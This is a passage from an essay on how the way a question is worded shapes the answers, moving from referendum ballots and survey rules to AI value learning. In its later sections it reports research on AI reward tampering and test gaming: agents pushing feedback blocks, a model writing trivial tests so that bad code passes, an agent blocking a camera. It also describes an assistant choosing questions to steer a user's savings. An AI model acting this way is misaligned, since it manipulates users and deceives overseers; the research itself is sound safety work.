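About half of those polled (51%) found the official question confusing. By August the gap in support for the separatist option had narrowed to three points (33% against 30%), and the Angus Reid Institute suggested that some people wanted to start the process only to send Ottawa a message. A separate Ipsos poll, reported by Global News, found a two-point gap in Calgary and Edmonton and none elsewhere. These gaps aren't purely wording effects, because voting to start a process is different from voting to leave a country.

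In the vote on October 19, 2026, 74.9% chose remaining and 25.1% chose starting the process, on a turnout of 70.4% (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). A wording effect of a few points could not have changed the winner, but the result left room to argue that voters had expressed views that were not on the ballot. *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a separatist leader who concluded that at least a quarter of Albertans think the province "needs to be treated better", and Smith, who said people had voted for "a stronger Alberta in a united Canada".

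The same ballot carried nine other questions, on immigration, voting and the constitution. Smith told reporters that the government had put forward questions on which it thought most Albertans already agreed with it, and that it would campaign for a Yes, Global News reported. Dana's fourth assistant also chose its question by the answer it expected. Several of the nine asked about two or three things at once. One combined lowering immigration, favouring economic migrants and giving Albertans first priority for new jobs, so a person who wanted only one of these could not answer accurately. Karine Millaire, a law professor, said in CBA National's *A ballot of word salads* (2026) that putting these subjects beside the question on separation also encouraged people to think critically about Alberta's place in Canada.

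Even so, voters rejected all four of the government's proposals on the constitution, though they approved its five on immigration and voting. Choosing the questions gave the government less control than it seems to have expected.

### Ballot titles in the United States

Many American states let elected officials or partisan boards write the description that voters see. In 2024 Ohio voted on whether to have a citizens' commission draw its electoral districts. Supporters had proposed the commission to end gerrymandering, or drawing districts to favour a party. Ohio's Republican-led ballot board wrote that the commission would be "required to gerrymander". The state's Supreme Court let the phrase stand, and the proposal lost.

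In 2016, Pennsylvania voters considered whether to raise the retirement age for judges to 75. The spring ballot mentioned that judges currently retired at 70, and voters narrowly rejected the change, though the count had no legal effect. Officials then removed the reference to 70, and in November voters narrowly approved the change. Someone who read only the second version might have thought they were introducing a retirement age rather than raising one. The results suggest that the wording mattered, but the November electorate was also much larger and made up differently, so the two votes aren't a clean test.

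The winning side sometimes complains about wording too. In 2021, Republicans in Pennsylvania called the text of a question on emergency powers unfairly biased. Their complaint led Berwood Yost to test the text against a plainer version in a split-sample poll. Voters still approved the Republicans' proposal.

The main restraint on biased wording in these states is a lawsuit. It usually comes just before officials print the ballots, and a court may defer to the people who wrote the text. The table compares this with the other systems.

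| Where | Who writes the question | Who can object to the wording | What an objection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually the government | An independent commission | Parliament can still ignore it |
| Canadian province voting on secession | Usually the provincial government | The House of Commons | Stops federal negotiations on secession |
| Ohio | A partisan board | Opponents, in court | A judge may order changes |

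### How much wording matters

Hastings and Cann (2014) wrote in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions* that there was little empirical evidence for the long-held belief that ballot text heavily influences voters. Burnett and Kogan (2015) tested this belief with a survey experiment in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* Different descriptions of a measure changed people's choices, even on contentious social issues that affected individual rights. The effect was much smaller when people also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Voters who know where a trusted organisation stands have less need to rely on the wording.

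In 2010, courts ordered changes to the descriptions of two California propositions, one on tax revenue and one on the state's global-warming law. Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its voters saw the old text while the rest of the state saw the new one. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses this accident to examine how far campaigns limit the effect of wording. Researchers have to allow for differences between Fresno's voters and other Californians, but they can study actual votes cast after a campaign rather than survey answers.

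In the best-known wording experiment, reported in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans thought the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a similar group thought it should "forbid" them, although the two amount to the same thing. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the test in the 1970s, when Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches, and still found a large gap.

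Bregje Holleman's later work suggests that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude. "Forbid" sounds harsher, so people with moderate views tend to answer No to both questions. If so, the wording changes how strong a preference must be to produce a Yes, but not the preference itself. That is a milder problem than preference construction, but a questioner can exploit it just as well. In Rugg's polls, a politician who wanted a majority for banning the speeches only had to choose the word "allow".

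Campaigns probably reduce the effect of wording in big referendums. Voters hear the question months in advance, each side explains why the other's description is misleading, and many people have made up their minds before they see the ballot. These protections are weakest for an obscure measure near the bottom of a long ballot, because people may first read it in the polling booth.

### Rules for surveys

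Most surveys have no campaign to correct misleading wording, so researchers test the questions themselves. They often run a pretest, in which a few people answer draft questions and explain what they think each one means. This catches misunderstandings such as the belief that the UK had not yet joined the EU. Split-sample tests then show whether two wordings that people understand equally well still produce different answers.

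The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires members who report survey results to publish the exact wording of the questions, along with any instructions or earlier questions that could reasonably be expected to influence the answers. The British Polling Council has a similar rule. Disclosure doesn't prevent loaded questions, but it lets critics identify them and test alternatives.

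The most detailed rules came out of a dispute over how to put a dollar value on an oil spill. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state estimated that American households would have paid a total of about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill. They used contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Critics replied that people had no such values until a surveyor asked. In one study that Exxon funded, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

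The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel to decide whether such surveys were reliable enough to use in court. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, led it, and Schuman was a member. Its 1993 report said that they could be a starting point for assessing damages if researchers followed strict rules, including these:

| Rule | What it guards against |
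|---|---|
| Ask what people would pay to protect something, and not what they would accept for losing it | The much higher figures that people give as sellers |
| Ask for a vote for or against a programme at a stated cost | Sums that people invent because they have never had to name one |
| Remind people of similar natural places, and of what else they could buy | Treating one lake or bird as the only thing worth saving |
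| Allow people to say that they would not vote | Answers from people with no view |
| Check that people would pay more for a larger benefit | Answers that express only general goodwill |
| Pretest carefully and publish the questionnaire | Hidden influence by whoever wrote it |

The rules can't remove the questioner's influence altogether. For example, the stated cost can anchor people's answers, which is one reason researchers usually vary it at random between people.

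The rule about buying and selling is the most interesting for constructed preferences because, as with the mugs in the 1990 experiment, no fact shows whether the seller's figure or the buyer's is right. The panel told researchers to be conservative by using whichever of two defensible methods gave the lower figure, so a plaintiff who wrote the survey couldn't inflate the damages by choosing the method. But this rule favours the polluter whenever the higher figure is closer to what people want, so it isn't neutral.

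### What carries over to value learners

These rules suit some parts of value learning well. When a company hires annotators, hundreds of people may answer the same question in the same interface, much as they would in a survey. An outside group could write or review the question, run a split-sample test, and publish the exact wording and the instructions. By the formula above, the test would need about 380 people per group, each answering once, to detect a shift as big as the one in the van experiment, from 55% to 65%.

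The rules for referendums also suit a public consultation on how AI assistants should behave, where everyone answers the same question and can see it in advance.

The Electoral Commission spends weeks on one sentence, while a savings assistant like Dana's may write millions of questions a day and adapt each one to what the person has just said. A regulator could test the assistant's standard opening question but not every follow-up, so it would have to test how the assistant chooses its questions. Publication would also help less, because other savers would learn little about their own conversations from Dana's question, and Dana might already have answered it. Publishing a referendum question, by contrast, alerts everyone it could mislead.

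Dana also lacks the protection that seems to work best, which is time to hear opposing arguments before deciding. Alberta's voters had five months between the announcement of the separation question and the vote, with two organised campaigns arguing over it. Dana may set her contribution within minutes of hearing the assistant's question.

Even if a commission could inspect every question, neutrality tests would do little to restrain someone who can choose among many acceptable questions and pick the one with the most convenient answer. The tests check the wording of a question that somebody has already chosen. "What can you spare?" and "What do you want to live on at 70?" are both short, clear and unambiguous, and a focus group might well approve both. Yet an assistant free to choose between them could decide whether Dana saved 3% or 10%. Alberta's cabinet had a similar freedom when it decided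 which nine subjects to put to voters.

An assistant could name both options when it asks Dana to choose between 3% and 10%, as the UK's 2016 ballot did with its two outcomes. This would stop it from favouring one option by leaving out the other. But Dana would still have to think of reasons, and her earlier conversation with the assistant could affect which ones came to mind. Survey codes treat earlier questions as part of the wording for this reason. For an assistant, the equivalent could be keeping a record of the whole conversation.

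The NOAA panel's approach may be more useful here because it doesn't require a neutral question. Designers could identify the answer that benefits the assistant or its owner, then require the assistant to use the defensible question least likely to produce that answer. If 3% were easier to process, the assistant would ask Dana about life at 70. It could no longer choose in its own favour, but Dana might save more than she would have wanted to after thinking about her rent.

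## Elicitation designs that limit the learner's choice

A rule about which question to ask helps only if the assistant follows it, and an assistant that gains from a 3% answer has an incentive to break it. Engineers can instead train the system so that the part that chooses the question gets no reward for a convenient answer, or they can prevent the system from choosing the question.

### Rating actions that did not happen

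*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns to raise the ratings, possibly by making the user easier to satisfy. Under the paper's remedy, decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out the first, asks the user to rate the second, and learns only from that rating. The user also judges an action's later effects, so the system doesn't have to plan ahead for future ratings.

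For example, a system can either advise someone or flatter them. The person would honestly rate advice 3 and flattery 1, but flattery adds 5 points to any rating they give right after hearing it.

| What the system just did | Rating of advice | Rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Advised | 3 | 1 |
| Flattered | 8 | 6 |

An ordinary system gets ratings only for the action it just took. It compares a 3 for advising with a 6 for flattering, so it learns to flatter. A decoupled system collects ratings from all four cells. Advising scores two points higher than flattering in both rows, so this system learns to advise.

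The general proof works the same way. Training changes the policy, π, in proportion to the rating multiplied by ∇log π(k), where k is the action the person rated. If c is the bonus that the other action added to the rating, its average contribution is

E[c × ∇log π(k)] = E[c] × E[∇log π(k)] = 0

The first step holds because the system drew the two actions independently. The second holds because probabilities add up to 1, so a bonus shared by every action can't give any of them an advantage.

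Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the feedback given to the agent as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
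| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval at all produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining problem. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed. A neural network that had already learned the task supplied the approval, so the results don't show how well the method works with human raters.

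The proof also assumes that influence raises or lowers every rating by the same amount, and preference construction violates this assumption. For example, a conversation about spare money raises Dana's approval of 3% and lowers her approval of 10%. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback on that same action, as when a system asks Dana what she can spare and then sets 3%. They suspect that decoupling could still work if a system rarely takes such actions, but they haven't proved it.

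Decoupling doesn't stop a system from changing someone by accident, either. If Dana's tastes shift, her later ratings reflect her new tastes, and the system learns to satisfy those. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as another version of their path-specific objectives, which have the same limitation. Decoupling also makes rating harder, because raters have to judge actions they never see carried out. People may be especially likely to construct their preferences when they answer such hypothetical questions.

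### Rewarding the question separately

A more recent method comes closer to Dana's problem. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a piece of code and then write the code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the way the model had written them. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then bad code that passed them.

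Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) rewards each step only with that step's own score, so a model no longer benefits from writing easy tests for its later code to pass. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than one trained without it, although both were scored in the same way. It still wrote better code, according to separate tests that it hadn't written.

A savings assistant that writes a question and then earns reward for satisfying the answer is in a similar position. Under MONA, a reviewer would score the question on how well they expect it to help Dana work out what she wants. A separate score would cover whether the assistant carried out her answer. The reviewer shouldn't see whether the payroll system accepted the request, because in another MONA experiment, basing approval on outcomes brought the cheating back.

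This protects Dana only if asking and setting count as separate steps. MONA can't prevent flattery within a single reply, and the assistant still gains by writing questions that impress the reviewer. Someone also has to tell the reviewer what makes a question good, and that guidance could determine the choice between 3% and 10% before any training starts.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the effects of imperfect approval. In a small simulated world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and get credit for two. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When approval came from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath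 trained this last agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, so more training might have helped. The agent also had few chances to cheat because it rarely finished anything.

### Fixed and random questions

The simplest way to stop the assistant from choosing its question is to make it open every conversation with the same one. This is a basic form of the counterfactual remedy. It takes almost no work to implement, but the designer then selects Dana's answer by choosing the question.

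A designer who doesn't want to favour either question could let chance decide. Let w be the probability that Dana hears the question about spare money. The expected reward function is then

e = w × R₃ + (1 − w) × R₁₀

This doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, so the process is unriggable as long as the assistant can't sway her another way. Among 1,000 savers like Dana, a fair coin leads to about 500 contributions of 3% and 500 of 10%, or 6.5% on average. If w is 0.9, the average is 3.7%. Each saver still gets either 3% or 10%, so no one contributes at the average rate.

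Equal weights aren't neutral, because the outcome depends on which questions are on the list. If the designer added a question about this month's bills that also led Dana to choose 3%, equal weights would give her a two-thirds chance of 3%. Randomising moves power from the assistant to whoever writes the list and sets the weights.

The random draw also has to be binding. If an assistant could restart a conversation once, whenever it drew the question about life at 70, it would raise the chance of the other question from 50% to 75%. The assistant must not be able to choose which question heads or tails stands for, either. If it could swap them for individual savers, it could give each one the convenient question without changing the overall mix, much like the agent in the chess example from Armstrong and colleagues.

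The advantage of randomising over a fixed question is that it works like a permanent split-sample test, so the designer can measure how much the wording changes people's answers on average. It can't show how any one person would have answered the other wording.

### Asking twice and abstaining

To find that out, the assistant has to ask the same person both questions. It could then act only if the answers agree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several such checks: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking about the same value in another way.

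Such a rule could leave many cases undecided. In the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, people rated nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. A system that abstained only when the gap exceeded 30 points would discard 17% of the PluriHarms answers instead of 29%, but it would also act on less consistent answers. To limit the extra work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small share of questions.

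People can also decide for themselves to abstain. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of this for language models, which can answer "equal" or "depends" when they face a moral dilemma. It leaves those answers out of the ranking but reports how common they are. Reporting both matters because a ranking based only on firm answers can make a group look more decided than it is.

Dana's two answers conflict, so the assistant abstains. If she currently saves nothing, she will continue to save nothing, the option she ranks last under both questions. A designer therefore has to decide what happens after an abstention. The assistant could show Dana her two answers and ask her to consider them together, or refer her to a human adviser. It could also set a temporary contribution that she would accept under either question.

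The assistant shouldn't choose the pair of questions used to check a preference. If it earns reward only for completed requests, it gains by asking about spare money in two slightly different ways and treating the matching answers as confirmation. Even when the questions are well chosen, matching answers don't prove that a preference is settled. Ariely and colleagues' experiments suggest that people treat their first answer as a precedent, so their answer to a second question asked straight away may just follow the first. Someone who misunderstands a question the same way each time will also pass every check.

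### Keeping disagreement visible

Most preference datasets don't record everything that affected an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. It could be the annotator's identity, their goal, or the wording of the question.

They prove that, with enough data, the Bradley–Terry model deals with hidden context by ranking options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. If Dana hears each question half the time, 3% beats 10% in half of the comparisons and 0% in all of them, so it scores 75%. The 10% option also scores 75%. If nine questions in ten are about spare money, 3% scores 95% and 10% scores 55%, so the mix of questions again decides the ranking.

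Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version estimates a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. A wide spread warns that something outside the data may be affecting people's answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies. Annotators had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the researchers didn't tell the model which. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the replies themselves explained. This share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected that the model lacked information.

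They also made the model cautious by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The better of two cautious versions did so for 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the caution, both versions did worse than the ordinary model.

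The method could still miss Dana's disagreement. If she picks 3% over 10% half the time, the two means are equal, and the formula gives 50% whatever the spreads are. She then looks indifferent, as she did under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons with other options might reveal the difference, but it would be easier to record which question produced each answer, so that the wording is no longer hidden.

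Neither approach stops an assistant from choosing its questions. A cautious score doesn't settle Dana's case either, because someone has to decide how much weight to give the less favourable of her two views.

### Interviews by language models

The designs so far mostly limit what the questioner can do, but open-ended interviews give it more freedom so that it might learn more. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing bread was acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model then predicted their judgements of new cases. The study had 388 participants, some of whom described their preferences in writing or labelled examples instead.

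The interviews led to better final predictions than people's own written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. The written descriptions were sometimes wrong. One person wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of interviewed people who said yes with the share of those who had written descriptions, and found no shift. This is some evidence against large shifts in one direction. But the check could miss smaller shifts, because each method had only 20 to 30 people per subject, and it could miss changes in opposite directions, because they would cancel out. The study also didn't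 reward GPT-4 for getting any particular answer.

Later experiments give more reason for caution. In 2026, Su and colleagues found that an hour-long interview hardly improved predictions of how people would resolve dilemmas, and Zheng and colleagues found that people checked recommendations less carefully after answering an assistant's questions. Li and colleagues had similarly warned that people might trust a model's predictions too much.

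A more deliberative design asks people to judge each other's values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested one with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each person chose a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed with a chatbot what an AI should focus on when replying. The chatbot summarised the person's value on a card, which they could edit. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and voted on whether those people had become wiser. The votes produced a "moral graph", a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations.

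The process took about 15 minutes, and 89% of participants felt well represented. But Johansson and colleagues' experiments with switched photographs showed that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, so participants' approval of a well-written card is weak evidence that the card captured a value they already held.

The voting stage gives the model even more influence. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write the stories so that each move looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing a second story in which someone moves in the opposite direction, and showing each version to half the participants. If majorities called both moves wise, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

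### What each design can stop

| Design | Does it stop the learner selecting an answer? | Does it stop lasting influence? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Removes the incentive if influence affects all ratings equally | No, side effects remain | Nothing by itself |
| MONA | Removes the reward for setting up an easy answer, but not for impressing the reviewer | No, but it removes one incentive | Nothing by itself |
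| Fixed question | Yes, for that question only | No | Nothing by itself |
| Random question | Yes, for that question only | No | The average effect of wording |
| Repeated questions with abstention | Partly, if someone else chooses the questions | No | Disagreement within one person |
| Distributional preference learning | No | No | Some hidden disagreement |
| Open-ended interviews | No, they give the questioner more freedom | No | People's reasons, as they describe them |

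Designers can combine these methods. Dana's assistant could ask both questions in a random order, record each answer with the wording of its question, and abstain if the answers conflicted. It would then have little control over her opening answers, but it could still influence her through follow-up questions and explanations unless the designer restricted those too.

Lasting influence is harder to prevent because it can build up over many conversations that each look harmless. Shift penalties target it directly, but they depend on a good model of how people change. A simpler precaution is to have someone other than the assistant ask Dana both questions again every year. This could reveal a lasting change, but not whether the assistant caused it, since something else, such as a rent increase, might have changed her answers.
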